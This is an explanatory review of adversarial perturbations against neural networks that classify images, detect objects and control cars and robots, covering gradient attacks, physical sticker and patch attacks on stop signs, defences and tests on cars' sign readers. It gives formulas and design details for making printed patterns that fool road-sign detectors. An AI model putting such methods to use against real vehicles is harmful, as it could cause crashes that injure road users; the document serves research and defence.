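# Robustness of learned driving and robot policies to small adversarial input perturbations

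## Small perturbations and learned policies: definitions and the question

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a machine-learning model's input, found by search, that is meant to make the model err. The change can be too small for a person to notice. Researchers first described the effect in 2013, in neural networks that label photographs. Related networks now steer cars, keep four-legged robots upright and move robot arms, so a wrong output becomes a wrong movement. The questions are whether these networks are also vulnerable to such perturbations and whether training on broad and varied data makes their behaviour stable.

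### The discovery

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns one label from a fixed list. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier give it a chosen wrong label. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a nearly identical image that the network got wrong, contrary to the usual assumption that a tiny change to a correctly labelled image would not change its label. They called such inputs adversarial examples. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled a series of these slightly altered photographs "ostrich".

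Random noise did far less harm than adversarial perturbations. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a classifier's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable to people, but the accuracy was still 51%.

### One step along the gradient, then many

The search in 2013 was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single calculation. Training a network means computing the gradient of its loss *J*, a number that measures how wrong the output is, with respect to the network's weights θ. The same calculation also gives the gradient with respect to the pixels, which tells an attacker whether to make each pixel slightly brighter or slightly darker to increase the loss. The fast gradient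 sign method moves every pixel by the same amount ε in that direction:

$$x_{adv} = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here *x* is the image, *y* is its correct label, and the sign function keeps only the plus or minus of each entry. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker can make to any pixel. With a budget of 0.25, one type of neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digit images. On photographs, a budget of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store, was enough to change a label the network assigned.

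Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeated the step many times with a smaller step size α:

$$x_{t+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x_t, y)\big)\big\}, \qquad x_0 = x$$

After each step, the attacker recomputes the gradient at the new image, and the clipping function keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. The gradient changes as the image changes, so many short steps track it better than one long step. On 50,000 photographs, the single-step attack halved the classifier's accuracy even at the smallest ε, but increasing ε had little further effect until the noise began to destroy the picture. The iterated versions caused more errors with finer changes.

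In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested the reliability of the iterated search by starting it from 100,000 random points around the same image. The runs ended at very similar losses, so many researchers use this version, projected gradient descent, as a standard strong attack. If it finds a harmful perturbation, the model is fragile, but finding none doesn't prove the model is robust, because a better search might find one. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that their runs cannot exclude a rare point with a much higher loss.

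### Why noise tests say little about the worst case

A toy model shows where the gap between chosen and random changes comes from. Its input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, with three colour values per pixel, for a total of 150,528 values. The model multiplies each value by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. The attacker can change each value by at most 0.01.

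The attacker raises every input that has a positive weight and lowers every input that has a negative one. Each change adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the output, so all 150,528 changes add about 15. If the direction of each change is random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical sum is 0.0001 times the square root of 150,528, or about 0.04. The attacker's perturbation has 388 times the effect of a typical random one, though both change each pixel by the same amount.

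If the model's decision flips when its output moves by 5, an attacker needs a third of the allowed perturbation to flip it. Random noise would have to change each input by about 1.3, which is more than the full range from black to white. Repeating the noise test doesn't help, because even an output shift of 0.4, less than 3% of the worst case, would occur fewer than once in 10²¹ random draws.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a general form of this result. If the boundary between two labels is nearly flat, random noise has to be about √*d* times as large as the worst-case change to flip the label, where *d* is the number of inputs. They also covered intermediate cases, in which an attacker can search only a random subspace of the input. With 1% of the dimensions, the attacker needs a change about ten times the worst-case size, which may still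 be invisible in a photograph, so partial control of the input is often enough to flip the label.

Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that near-linear behaviour is the main cause of adversarial examples. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) casts doubt on that claim, reporting that real networks are markedly less linear along the gradient-sign direction than along random ones. The toy model explains why direction matters so much more than size when there are many inputs, but it does not describe in detail how a deep network behaves.

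The distinction it illustrates is between two kinds of robustness. Let *S* be the set of perturbations δ within the budget, and *L* the loss:

$$\text{average case: } \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\big] \qquad\qquad \text{worst case: } \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Average-case robustness is performance under random or natural disturbances, and worst-case robustness is performance under the most harmful disturbance allowed. Robots also show a gap between the two. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) pushed a simulated four-legged robot at random in four standard tests, and it never fell in 1,000 trials. A neural network trained to choose pushes within the same limits made it fall every time.

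### Three meanings of "small"

The literature calls at least three different things a small perturbation.

In the work described so far, the attacker may change every pixel, but only slightly. In most of their experiments, Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by at most 16 levels on the 0-to-255 brightness scale, because people see changes of that size as slight noise, if they notice them at all.

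An adversarial patch, by contrast, covers only a small part of the scene, but the attacker may change the pixels there without limit. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) optimised one pattern over many photographs, positions, sizes and rotations so that it would work in new scenes. A network labelled a picture of a tabletop "banana" with 97% confidence, then "toaster" with 99% confidence once their printed sticker was on the table. The sticker is conspicuous, though people might take it for decoration. Brown and colleagues pointed out that defences against small perturbations may not help against patches, because a patch changes pixels far more than those defences allow for.

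The third meaning concerns a physical quantity and need not involve an image. When Shi and colleagues attacked a stronger walking controller, they allowed an error of at most 3 degrees in the robot's estimate of its own orientation, 15 newtons of force on each foot (roughly the weight of a 1.5-kilogram bag) and 0.5 metres per second on the speed commands. They took such limits from practice, where a motion-capture system showed that the robot's orientation estimate was sometimes almost 3 degrees off on a flat indoor floor. Errors of this size are therefore ordinary, but an attacker chooses when they occur and in which direction.

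Sizes such as 16 brightness levels, 5% of the image area and 3 degrees of tilt have no common scale. A model can be stable under one kind of small change and fail under another, so a claim that it is robust means little unless the claim specifies the set *S*.

### What the attacker knows

Both gradient formulas require access to the model's internals. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines a white-box attack as one where the attacker has complete access to the target, including its architecture and parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most observe the target's outputs.

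A black-box transfer attack doesn't need the target model's gradient. The attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute model and uses it on the target. This can work because different models often make the same mistakes. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that some adversarial examples fool networks trained on entirely separate data. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, measured the effect on handwritten digits. Among neural networks trained on separate parts of the data, at least 49% of the examples made for one network also fooled another. Transfer between different kinds of model was less consistent, and a neural network misclassified between 1% and 38% of the examples, depending on the model they came from. They also attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. After they used 800 queries to train a substitute, Amazon's classifier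 misclassified 96% of the altered inputs and Google's misclassified 89%.

A white-box result shows what a well-informed attacker could do, and transfer attacks are usually less effective. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to classify small colour photographs correctly even when attacked. It classified 46% correctly under their strongest white-box attack and more than 64% under transfer attacks.

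An attacker's knowledge of a robot also depends on how much of the robot's execution of a task it can access. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier attacks assumed access to the entire execution. In that paper, the attacker had only a short opening stretch, from which it had to compute a patch for everything that followed.

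### From labels to actions

A detector finds the objects in an image, draws a box around each and labels it. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) argued in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* that detectors should be harder to fool than classifiers, because a detector must find its own boxes and places them imprecisely, which should disrupt a finely tuned adversarial pattern. They fooled two standard detectors, but needed large perturbations to do it.

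A policy is a function that maps observations to actions. The observations may be camera images, sensor readings or a written instruction, and the actions may be a steering angle or a set of joint positions. Errors are harder to define for a policy than for a classifier, whose label is either right or wrong, because a steering angle that is one degree off may have no consequence. An attack on a policy can therefore succeed at two levels. Model-level success means that the perturbation changes the network's output on a frame or a share of frames. System-level success means that the car or robot fails at its task.

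Model-level success does not determine system-level success, because a policy normally runs in a closed loop, where its actions change what it observes next. In an open-loop test, the inputs are recorded and fixed. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) applies this contrast to a single small error in a robot's action. In the open-loop condition, the robot replays the rest of its recorded plan despite the error, while in the closed-loop condition, the policy replans at every later step. Many robot-arm policies fall between the two. For example, OpenVLA-OFT is a vision-language-action model, a robot policy built on a pretrained vision-language model that takes images and an instruction and outputs actions. It plans eight steps at a time at 20 steps per second, so the robot moves for 0.4 seconds based on one observation.

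Open-loop and closed-loop tests can give very different results. In *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026), some robot-arm policies looked well protected against a steady 10-millimetre error in a sensor reading when tested in open loop, but none of them kept that protection in closed loop.

### Two expectations

One expectation is that a policy built on a fragile network will also be fragile. A driving network that receives a camera image has as many inputs as a classifier that receives the same image, and designers train both with the same gradient methods. An attacker can still change all 150,528 input values when the output is a steering angle instead of a label. The closed loop may even increase the effect of an attack, since a wrong action puts the robot in a new situation and errors can build up from there.

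Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, tested that last point on OpenVLA-OFT in simulation. They attacked the policy with a patch for two seconds, then removed the patch and let the robot continue. It finished 36.2% of the tasks. When they instead disturbed the robot's actions by the same amounts in random directions, it finished 89.9%, and when they kept to one random direction throughout, it finished 87.0%. The attacker's choice of direction is therefore the likely cause of the damage, much as in the toy model, because random errors of the same size did far less harm even when they persisted in one direction.

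The opposite expectation is that acting in the world protects a policy. It rests on feedback, changing viewpoints and broad training.

Feedback lets a policy notice and correct errors, and there is good evidence that this works for ordinary disturbances. *ActOR* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that moves objects in a mock operating room. When experimenters disturbed it, for instance by moving an object or misaligning its grasp, it succeeded in 51.7% of trials if it could retry and replan, and in 8.3% if it had to follow a fixed plan. But feedback does not help every policy. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests the same robot-arm policies after a sudden change with either live images or only the last image from before the change. For most kinds of change, the policies scored lower with live images.

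The second reason is that a perturbation tuned to one image has to keep working as a car approaches and the camera's distance and angle change. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (July 2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues concluded from printed stop signs that detectors would get most frames right. Five months later, three of the same researchers reported fooling detectors.

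The third reason is breadth of training, which was disputed before most of the robot experiments were done. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* recounts a 2018 exchange between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two writers on AI risk. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave odd exceptions in whatever a network learns, which a capable adversary could find and which more computing power alone would not remove. Christiano guessed that classifying every perturbed image correctly takes a larger model and more data than classifying most of them correctly, and that with enough of both, adversarial training would probably work. Adversarial training means training on perturbed inputs produced by attacks on the model. Christiano's forecast depends on it, so he was making a weaker claim than that broad data will be enough.

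### What "trained on a broad distribution" means

For policies trained in simulation, breadth usually comes from domain randomisation, in which designers vary the simulated world at random during training. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) varied the number and shape of stray objects, all the textures, the lights, the camera position and the image noise. They hoped that, with enough variety, the model would treat the real world as one more variation. For walking robots, designers also vary pushes, sensor noise and the physics itself. *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (2021) states the assumption formally. If φ stands for everything that can differ between worlds, the randomised distribution must give the real world's φ a probability above zero.

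That condition is enough under ordinary circumstances but very weak against an adversary. A simulator that adds random noise of ±0.01 to every pixel can produce the toy model's worst-case perturbation, but only with a probability of one in 2^150,528. Shi and colleagues suspected a similar problem in walking robots, where a harmful disturbance is a long sequence of well-timed values that independent random draws would hardly ever produce.

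For general-purpose robot arms, breadth in the training data comes from pooling recorded demonstrations. The best-known collection, introduced in *Open X-Embodiment* (2023), contains more than a million recorded movements from 22 types of robot and involved 21 institutions. But *A tutorial note on collecting simulated data for vision-language-action models* (2025) reports that 60% of the demonstrations are pick-and-place tasks and that a quarter of the data comes from a single make of arm. Pooling adds variety in arms, rooms and objects, but no inputs that someone searched for to cause a failure.

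Goodfellow and colleagues ran a small early test of whether the difference between random and adversarial perturbations matters. Networks trained on digits with random noise of the same size as the attack still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial examples, about as many as a network trained without noise. Training on adversarial examples reduced the error on them to 17.9%.

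## Stickers on stop signs: the experiments of 2016 to 2018

The earliest attacks altered image files. An attacker who cannot get into a car's computer has to change the scene in front of its camera instead, and the perturbation must still work when the camera captures it. Between 2016 and 2018, several research groups disagreed about whether it could, and most of their debate concerned stop signs.

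### Printed photographs

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues printed ordinary and adversarial photographs on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone, and gave the cropped images to the classifier they had attacked. They took the photos roughly head-on in normal indoor light and did not adapt the perturbations to the printer or the camera.

Many of the perturbations still fooled the classifier after the images were printed and photographed. When the single-step gradient attack could change each pixel by at most 16 brightness levels, the classifier labelled about 36% of the adversarial images correctly both before and after printing, compared with 80% of the printed clean images. A stronger attack, which takes many small steps towards the label to which the classifier assigns the lowest probability, cut accuracy to 1% on the image files but only to 60% on photographs of the printed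 versions.

Kurakin and colleagues measured this loss with a destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial images that the classifier labels correctly again after a transformation. Printing and photographing destroyed 12.5% of the single-step examples and 72.2% of the iterated ones, which were more effective as digital files. With a budget of 4 levels, the rates were 47% and 90%. The iterated examples probably fared worse because many small steps produce a finely adjusted pattern, which printing and photographing wipe out. In simulations, changes in brightness and contrast had little effect, while blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80% or 90% of the iterated examples.

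Whether even the single-step attack survives printing seems to depend on the equipment. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with budgets of 2 to 16 levels and reports that printing destroyed the plain single-step and iterated perturbations. When the attack instead computed its loss from the model's predictions on printed and photographed images, accuracy fell to zero in many cases. Kurakin and colleagues had already described their own results as a lower bound on what an attack that modelled the camera could do.

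### The argument from distance and angle

Photographing a sheet of paper with a phone poorly reproduces what a car's camera sees. Wiyatno and colleagues point out that the printed examples seem to work only with small variations in lighting, distance and camera angle. In their July 2017 paper, *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu and colleagues argued that this limitation protects cars. They reasoned that if a perturbation works only from a narrow range of distances, an approaching car will classify the sign correctly in most frames, and a simple majority vote over recent frames will give the right answer.

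They tested the idea on YOLO, a detector that processes the whole image in one pass. They altered 100 cropped photographs of stop signs with each of three attacks, using a large budget of 51 brightness levels for the single-step attack. They then printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. From half a metre, YOLO detected 65% of the clean printed signs and 29% of those altered by the iterated attack. From 1.5 metres, it detected 28% and 27%, respectively. They also attached larger prints to a real stop sign, which was still bigger than the prints, and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely misclassified the altered signs. In one run, it labelled a sign "sports ball" for two frames and labelled it correctly in all the others.

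The measured detection rates support the conclusion less well than the drive does. At half a metre, the attack more than halved the detection rate. At 1.5 metres, YOLO already missed most of the clean signs, so few detections were left for the attack to prevent. A coarser pattern, made to fool a sign classifier, worked better from further away. It lowered the detection rate from 67% to 47% at half a metre, and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues took this to mean that each pattern has a distance at which it works best. They also admitted that their attack on YOLO was inefficient, because it pushed every number in the detector's output towards zero, including many unrelated to stop signs.

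Other researchers objected at once. In Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world*, Ian Goodfellow said the results showed that adversarial examples "do clearly interfere" with the detector. Nicolas Papernot said a more sophisticated attacker would probably design a pattern to work from different angles from the start.

### Optimising over expected transformations

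In *Robust adversarial inputs*, a post that OpenAI published on 17 July, Athalye (2017) conceded that ordinary adversarial examples fail when the view changes. A classifier labelled an altered picture of a cat "desktop computer", but enlarging the picture by 0.2% restored the label "tabby cat". However, the post also presented images that kept their wrong label when the scale, rotation and position changed at random.

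Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, set out the method, which they called expectation over transformation. An ordinary attack looks for an image that the classifier mislabels as it stands. Their attack looks for one that the classifier mislabels on average over a whole distribution *T* of changes the image might undergo on its way to the classifier:

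$$\arg\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y^{*}\mid t(x')\big) \;-\; \lambda\, d\big(t(x'),\,t(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here *x* is the original image, *x′* is the altered one and *t* is a transformation drawn from *T*, such as a rotation followed by some camera noise. The first term is the log probability the classifier gives the attacker's chosen label *y\**. The second penalises the visible difference *d* between the two images after the transformation, weighted by λ. The attacker can't compute the average over all transformations exactly, so at every step they draw a fresh sample of transformations, calculate the gradient through each one and follow the mean gradient.

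The method also works for solid objects, where *x* is the colour pattern on the surface and *t* renders the object in some pose, at some distance and under some light. For a fixed pose, each pixel of the rendered image is a weighted sum of pixels in the colour pattern, so the gradient is easy to calculate.

Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 photographs and applied 1,000 random transformations to each. On average, the classifier gave the label the attacker had chosen in 96.4% of cases and the correct one in 0.9%. They then 3D-printed a toy turtle and a baseball and photographed each 100 times from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs and "turtle" in 2. It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59 and correctly in 10.

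However, a perturbation generally has to be larger to withstand a wider range of transformations. An image that must withstand only rotations of up to 30 degrees needs less change than one that must also withstand shifts and rescaling, and solid objects usually need larger perturbations than flat images.

In December 2017, Brown and colleagues published an adversarial patch optimized over an average that also included different scenes, so an attacker can print it without knowing where it will end up. The patch is so salient to the network that it determines the classification whatever else is in view, rather than disguising one object as another. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) put the pattern on the camera lens instead, as a sticker that looks much like dust.

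### The sticker attack

In the summer of 2017, researchers also began to alter real road signs. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, introduced a method called Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2, which looks for the perturbation δ that minimises a sum of three terms:

$$\arg\min_{\delta}\; \lambda\,\lVert M_x\cdot\delta\rVert_p \;+\; \mathrm{NPS} \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^{V}}\, J\big(f_\theta(x_i+T_i(M_x\cdot\delta)),\,y^{*}\big)$$

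The first term keeps the perturbation small. *M<sub>x</sub>* is a mask, a grid of ones and zeros that confines the change to chosen parts of the sign, since an attacker cannot control the background. Eykholt and colleagues shaped their mask so that the change would resemble graffiti, which people are used to seeing on signs and ignore. To position the mask, they first ran the search over the whole sign, with a penalty that favours changing few pixels, and found where the changes were concentrated.

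NPS stands for non-printability score. For each colour in the perturbation, it multiplies the distances to all the colours a printer can produce. The product is zero if the colour matches any printable one and grows as the colour moves away from all of them. Without this term, the search could produce colours that can't be printed.

The last term is the loss *J* of the classifier *f<sub>θ</sub>* with respect to the attacker's label *y\**, averaged over a set *X<sup>V</sup>* of pictures of the sign. Minimizing it pushes the classifier toward that label. Some of the pictures are real photographs taken from different distances and angles and in different light, and others are synthetic variants with altered brightness or cropping. The alignment function *T<sub>i</sub>* rotates and scales the perturbation to match the sign in each picture. The method is close to expectation over transformation,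 but Eykholt and colleagues included real photographs because they suspected that simulated changes miss some physical effects.

Their main target was LISA-CNN, a small network they had trained on the 17 most common signs in LISA, a set of American road-sign images. It labelled 91% of the test images correctly. In the best-known version of the attack, they put black and white stickers resembling abstract art on a real stop sign to make the network label it "Speed Limit 45". They photographed the sign in the lab from 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) away and up to 60 degrees to the side. LISA-CNN gave the speed-limit label every time, and the often repeated figure of 100% comes from just these 15 photographs. The margin was sometimes narrow. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, the network's confidence was 37% for the speed limit and 31% for the stop sign. A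 second sticker design, which imitated written graffiti, worked in 10 of the 15 positions.

They then filmed the sign from a car approaching from about 250 feet (76 metres) away at up to 20 miles per hour, and classified every tenth frame. LISA-CNN classified the unaltered sign correctly in every frame. It classified the stickered sign as a speed limit sign in 84.8% of frames, and a poster covering the entire sign worked in every frame. They also trained a second network, GTSRB-CNN, on German signs with American stop signs added. A new set of stickers worked against it in 12 of 15 lab positions and in 87.5% of the frames from the car.

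These results all come from testing models alone, specifically classifiers given images that had been cropped to the sign by hand. When Eykholt and colleagues cropped at random instead, keeping most of the sign in the picture, the networks gave the attacker's chosen label less often, in 70% of cases for LISA-CNN and 60% for GTSRB-CNN, but still misclassified the sign in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively. The researchers did not test a detector, a complete car or any driving decision, and tests on cars on sale came only years later. They noted that a car would probably vote over several frames before acting, and chose their measurements accordingly.

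Popular accounts left out these limits. *Confusing Self-Driving Cars by Altering Road Signs*, an August 2017 post on the widely read security blog Schneier on Security, said that the stickers could cause a car to mistake a stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit sign, although the only car involved was the one that carried the camera.

### The reply: a classifier is not a detector

In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (October 2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the sticker group's own pictures and videos. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object, then classifies each one. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as real ones.

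Lu and colleagues gave several reasons why attacks that fooled the classifier did not fool detectors. Cropping a sign tightly and resizing the crop to a standard format removes most of the effect of distance and slant, so the classifier had an easier view than any camera on the road would provide. The crops were also only 32 by 32 pixels, which may mean that fewer pixels need to change. A detector's boxes are imprecise, so the pattern's position within the box varies. The detector can also use the sign's surroundings, which the crop had removed.

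They also had a more theoretical doubt. If a pattern stays adversarial across two viewing angles and a range of scales, the network's errors must follow the geometry of viewing. It was unclear why training would produce such errors, and they thought the cropping was a simpler explanation. The 3D-printed turtle that Athalye and colleagues made public at the end of the same month is evidence against this doubt, because it kept its wrong label when viewed from many sides, although it fooled a classifier rather than a detector.

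The stickers in the October test had been optimised against LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, so showing them to YOLO was a transfer attack between very different models. Its failure is weak evidence about how patterns designed for YOLO would perform. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet produced a physical object that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

### Fooling the detectors

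That changed within about two months, partly through Lu's own work. In December 2017, Lu and colleagues looked for changes to a stop sign that would minimise Faster R-CNN's stop-sign score, averaged over frames from 12 videos of a camera approaching real signs. A tiny change hid the sign in a single image, but hiding it in all the frames took a large one. They made three patterns that reliably fooled the detector when inserted digitally into new videos, then printed them and drove past. Two of the printed patterns worked only occasionally. The third, which looked much more extreme, was more effective, though they warned that the sign's poor contrast with the trees behind it may have helped.

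The sticker group published a short demonstration in the same month, *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017), in which YOLO detected a stickered stop sign only when the camera was close, probably too late for a car to brake safely. A full study followed in 2018. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, explained what they had to change in RP2. The version of YOLO they attacked divides the image into 361 cells and predicts five boxes for each, and the sign disappears only if none of these 1,805 boxes reports it with enough confidence. The new loss is therefore the highest stop-sign probability in any box:

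$$J_d(x,y) = \max_{s\in S^2,\; b\in B} P\big(s,b,y,f_\theta(x)\big)$$

In this formula, *s* runs over the cells, *b* over the boxes in each cell, and *y* is the stop-sign label. Early attempts failed when the sign moved within the image. Eykholt and colleagues solved this by placing and rotating the sign at random in each round of the search. This applied expectation over transformation to the difficulty that Lu and colleagues had described. They also replaced the size penalty with one that favours smooth patterns, because blocky ones stopped working at a distance.

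The researchers filmed the altered signs starting 30 feet (9 metres) away and continuing until the sign left the picture, then counted the frames in which the detector found no stop sign. To test whether the attack transferred to another detector, they ran Faster R-CNN on the same videos.

| Detector and setting | Poster over the whole sign | Two stickers |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% |
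| YOLO v2, outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN (transfer), indoors | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Faster R-CNN (transfer), outdoors | 40.2% | 18.9% |

The attack was weaker outdoors in every case, and the stickers transferred badly there. The count includes every frame without a detection, so the pattern may not have caused all of the misses. In a more preliminary test, stickers on walls and cupboards made YOLO detect nonexistent stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames.

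Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, tested their attack on Faster R-CNN with a better control, a real stop sign beside the altered one. They used expectation over transformation and attacked the labels of all the proposed regions at once. To keep the sign recognisable to people, they changed only the red area and left the white lettering alone. In a car park, they drove towards the two signs at 5 to 15 miles per hour, starting about 200 feet (60 metres) away. The detector found the real sign in every frame of all three videos, but recognised the altered ones as stop signs in only one of 1,217 frames. In the video of a sign designed to be detected as a person, it labelled the altered sign a person in 190 of 405 frames and did not detect it in 214.

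Chen and colleagues acknowledged that these signs were conspicuous, and that a person would probably notice the pattern but still read the sign. When they weakened the perturbation, the success rate of the "person" sign in indoor photographs fell from 87% to 13%. The attack also transferred poorly to other detectors. Six of the seven others they list found a stop sign in all 15 test photographs of the pattern made without a particular target label.

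Lu and colleagues were right that patterns tuned to one view fail easily, that results on cropped signs do not carry over to detectors, and that a pattern must be large to keep working as the car moves. They were wrong to expect changing views and imprecise boxes to protect the detector. An attacker can optimise a pattern over any source of variation they can simulate, and adding more sources makes the pattern larger but not impossible. Patterns optimised this way also defeat Lu and colleagues' majority vote, since the best ones in 2018 hid the sign in most frames.

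No one in the exchange had evidence about how a car would behave. The sticker group suggested in a Robohub article, *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*, that a real vehicle would miss the sign and might crash at the junction. In their 2018 paper, Eykholt and colleagues more cautiously called it an open question whether such attacks could compromise a full control pipeline. Chen and colleagues likewise noted that safety-critical systems probably do not use a ready-made detector that also detects sports balls.

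### Other networks, other results

LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN became the standard targets for later attacks on sign classifiers, which raises the question of how much of the original result was due to those two networks. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) trained eight architectures on both the American and the German data: three designed for road signs, including LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, and five general-purpose image classifiers. They attacked each with an inconspicuous perturbation in the style of RP2 and with a more visible one.

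On image files, the LISA-CNN design was the easiest to fool. The general-purpose networks were much less vulnerable overall, and Pavlitska and colleagues describe two, MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2, as resistant to both versions. However, they used the same attack settings for every architecture, so a search tuned to one of the resistant networks might have done better.

They also printed altered stop signs for the three road-sign designs, pinned them to a white wall and moved a camera towards them. The table gives the share of frames in which the network's output was the attacker's label.

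| Network design | Training data | Inconspicuous | Visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | American | 100% | 100% |
| GTSRB-CNN | American | 52% | 61% |
| CNN-STN | American | 0% | 0% |
| LISA-CNN | German | 1.7% | 39% |
| GTSRB-CNN | German | 2.7% | 4.6% |
| CNN-STN | German | 0% | 100% |

The first row reproduces the famous result. But the same small network, trained on the German images, reported the attacker's label in under 2% of frames with the inconspicuous pattern. Pavlitska and colleagues attribute the difference to dataset size, about 6,800 American images against 52,000 German ones. That would fit the view that more data brings stability, but the German set also has 43 kinds of sign instead of 16. In addition, CNN-STN, a network that can straighten its input before classifying it, reported the attacker's label more often under the visible attack when trained on the German images.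 Its zeros are also odd, because the attack on the American version had worked very well on the image file. The patterns were almost invisible, and Pavlitska and colleagues think this may be why they did not survive printing, much as in 2016. A zero means only that the network never gave the attacker's label, and it may still have given a different wrong one.

### Changing the signs instead

Road signs have an unusual property for a machine-learning problem, which is that a public authority decides what they look like. Shua, David and Sharif (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design*, proposed to use this freedom for defence. Adversarial training adjusts only the network. They looked for the combination of a network *F* and a sign standard *S* with the lowest loss under the worst perturbation:

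$$\min_{S,\,F}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\,s_i\sim S,\;\, x\sim I(s_i)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\, L\big(F(x+\delta),\,y_i\big)\Big]$$

The standard *S* contains one design *s<sub>i</sub>* for each type of sign, and *I*(*s<sub>i</sub>*) is the set of images that cameras might take of signs built to that design. Shua and colleagues varied the symbols and their colours but kept the outer shapes, because a triangle already means a warning. For each of seven signs, they picked the best of several symbols, such as different silhouettes of a bicycle. They then adjusted the colours by gradient descent while training the network.

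The published RP2 sticker positions, chosen for stop signs, worked poorly on these seven signs, so Shua and colleagues built a stronger variant to make the test fair. It searches for the four most damaging positions and allows stickers of any colour. With stickers over about 5% of the image, a network with adversarial training labelled 67.5% of the attacked images correctly under the existing sign designs and 83.9% under the new ones. Against changes of up to 8 brightness levels in every pixel, the new designs raised accuracy from 49.3% to 74.4%. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose. The new colours contributed more to the improvement than the new symbols did.

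The 108 participants in an online study correctly identified 94% of the existing signs, 93% of those redesigned to resist stickers and 90% of those redesigned to resist pixel changes. Shua and colleagues ran all the attacks on computer-generated images. The network still mislabelled about one in six of the redesigned signs when they carried adversarial stickers.

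## Traffic-sign recognition in cars on sale

Many new cars have a camera that reads road signs. A neural network finds the sign in the image and the dashboard displays it. In some cars, the cruise control can also adopt the speed limit. Carmakers don't publish these networks, so an attacker has to compute a pattern on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the car's network. A tester outside the company sees only the final result, usually on the dashboard.

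The stop-sign experiments of 2016 to 2018 did not test the sign-recognition system of any car on sale. Over the next few years, three groups reported successful attacks on such systems, each on a single car or a single make of camera. In 2025, a fourth group tried published attacks on four car models, and most of the attacks had no effect.

### Tests on one system at a time

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, altered speed limit signs to make a car read a different limit. They kept the changes to shades of grey, which a driver might take for wear or sun damage. They expected fewer than 5% of their patterns to fool the car, so they screened them before printing any. They showed about 1,500 candidates on a television, photographed the screen from different positions, and gave the photographs to a classifier they had not used to make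 the patterns. About 100 candidates fooled it in more than 90% of the views, and the researchers chose a small set of these by hand.

About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car on a test track at 30 to 70 km/h, and these did so on almost every lap. But the signs had already passed a demanding selection, so the 40% is a poor estimate of how often a new pattern would transfer. It also includes an unexpected failure in which the sign reader froze for about a minute. Morgulis and colleagues counted an attack as unsuccessful if the car showed no reaction to the sign, because ignoring a suspicious sign is a valid response.

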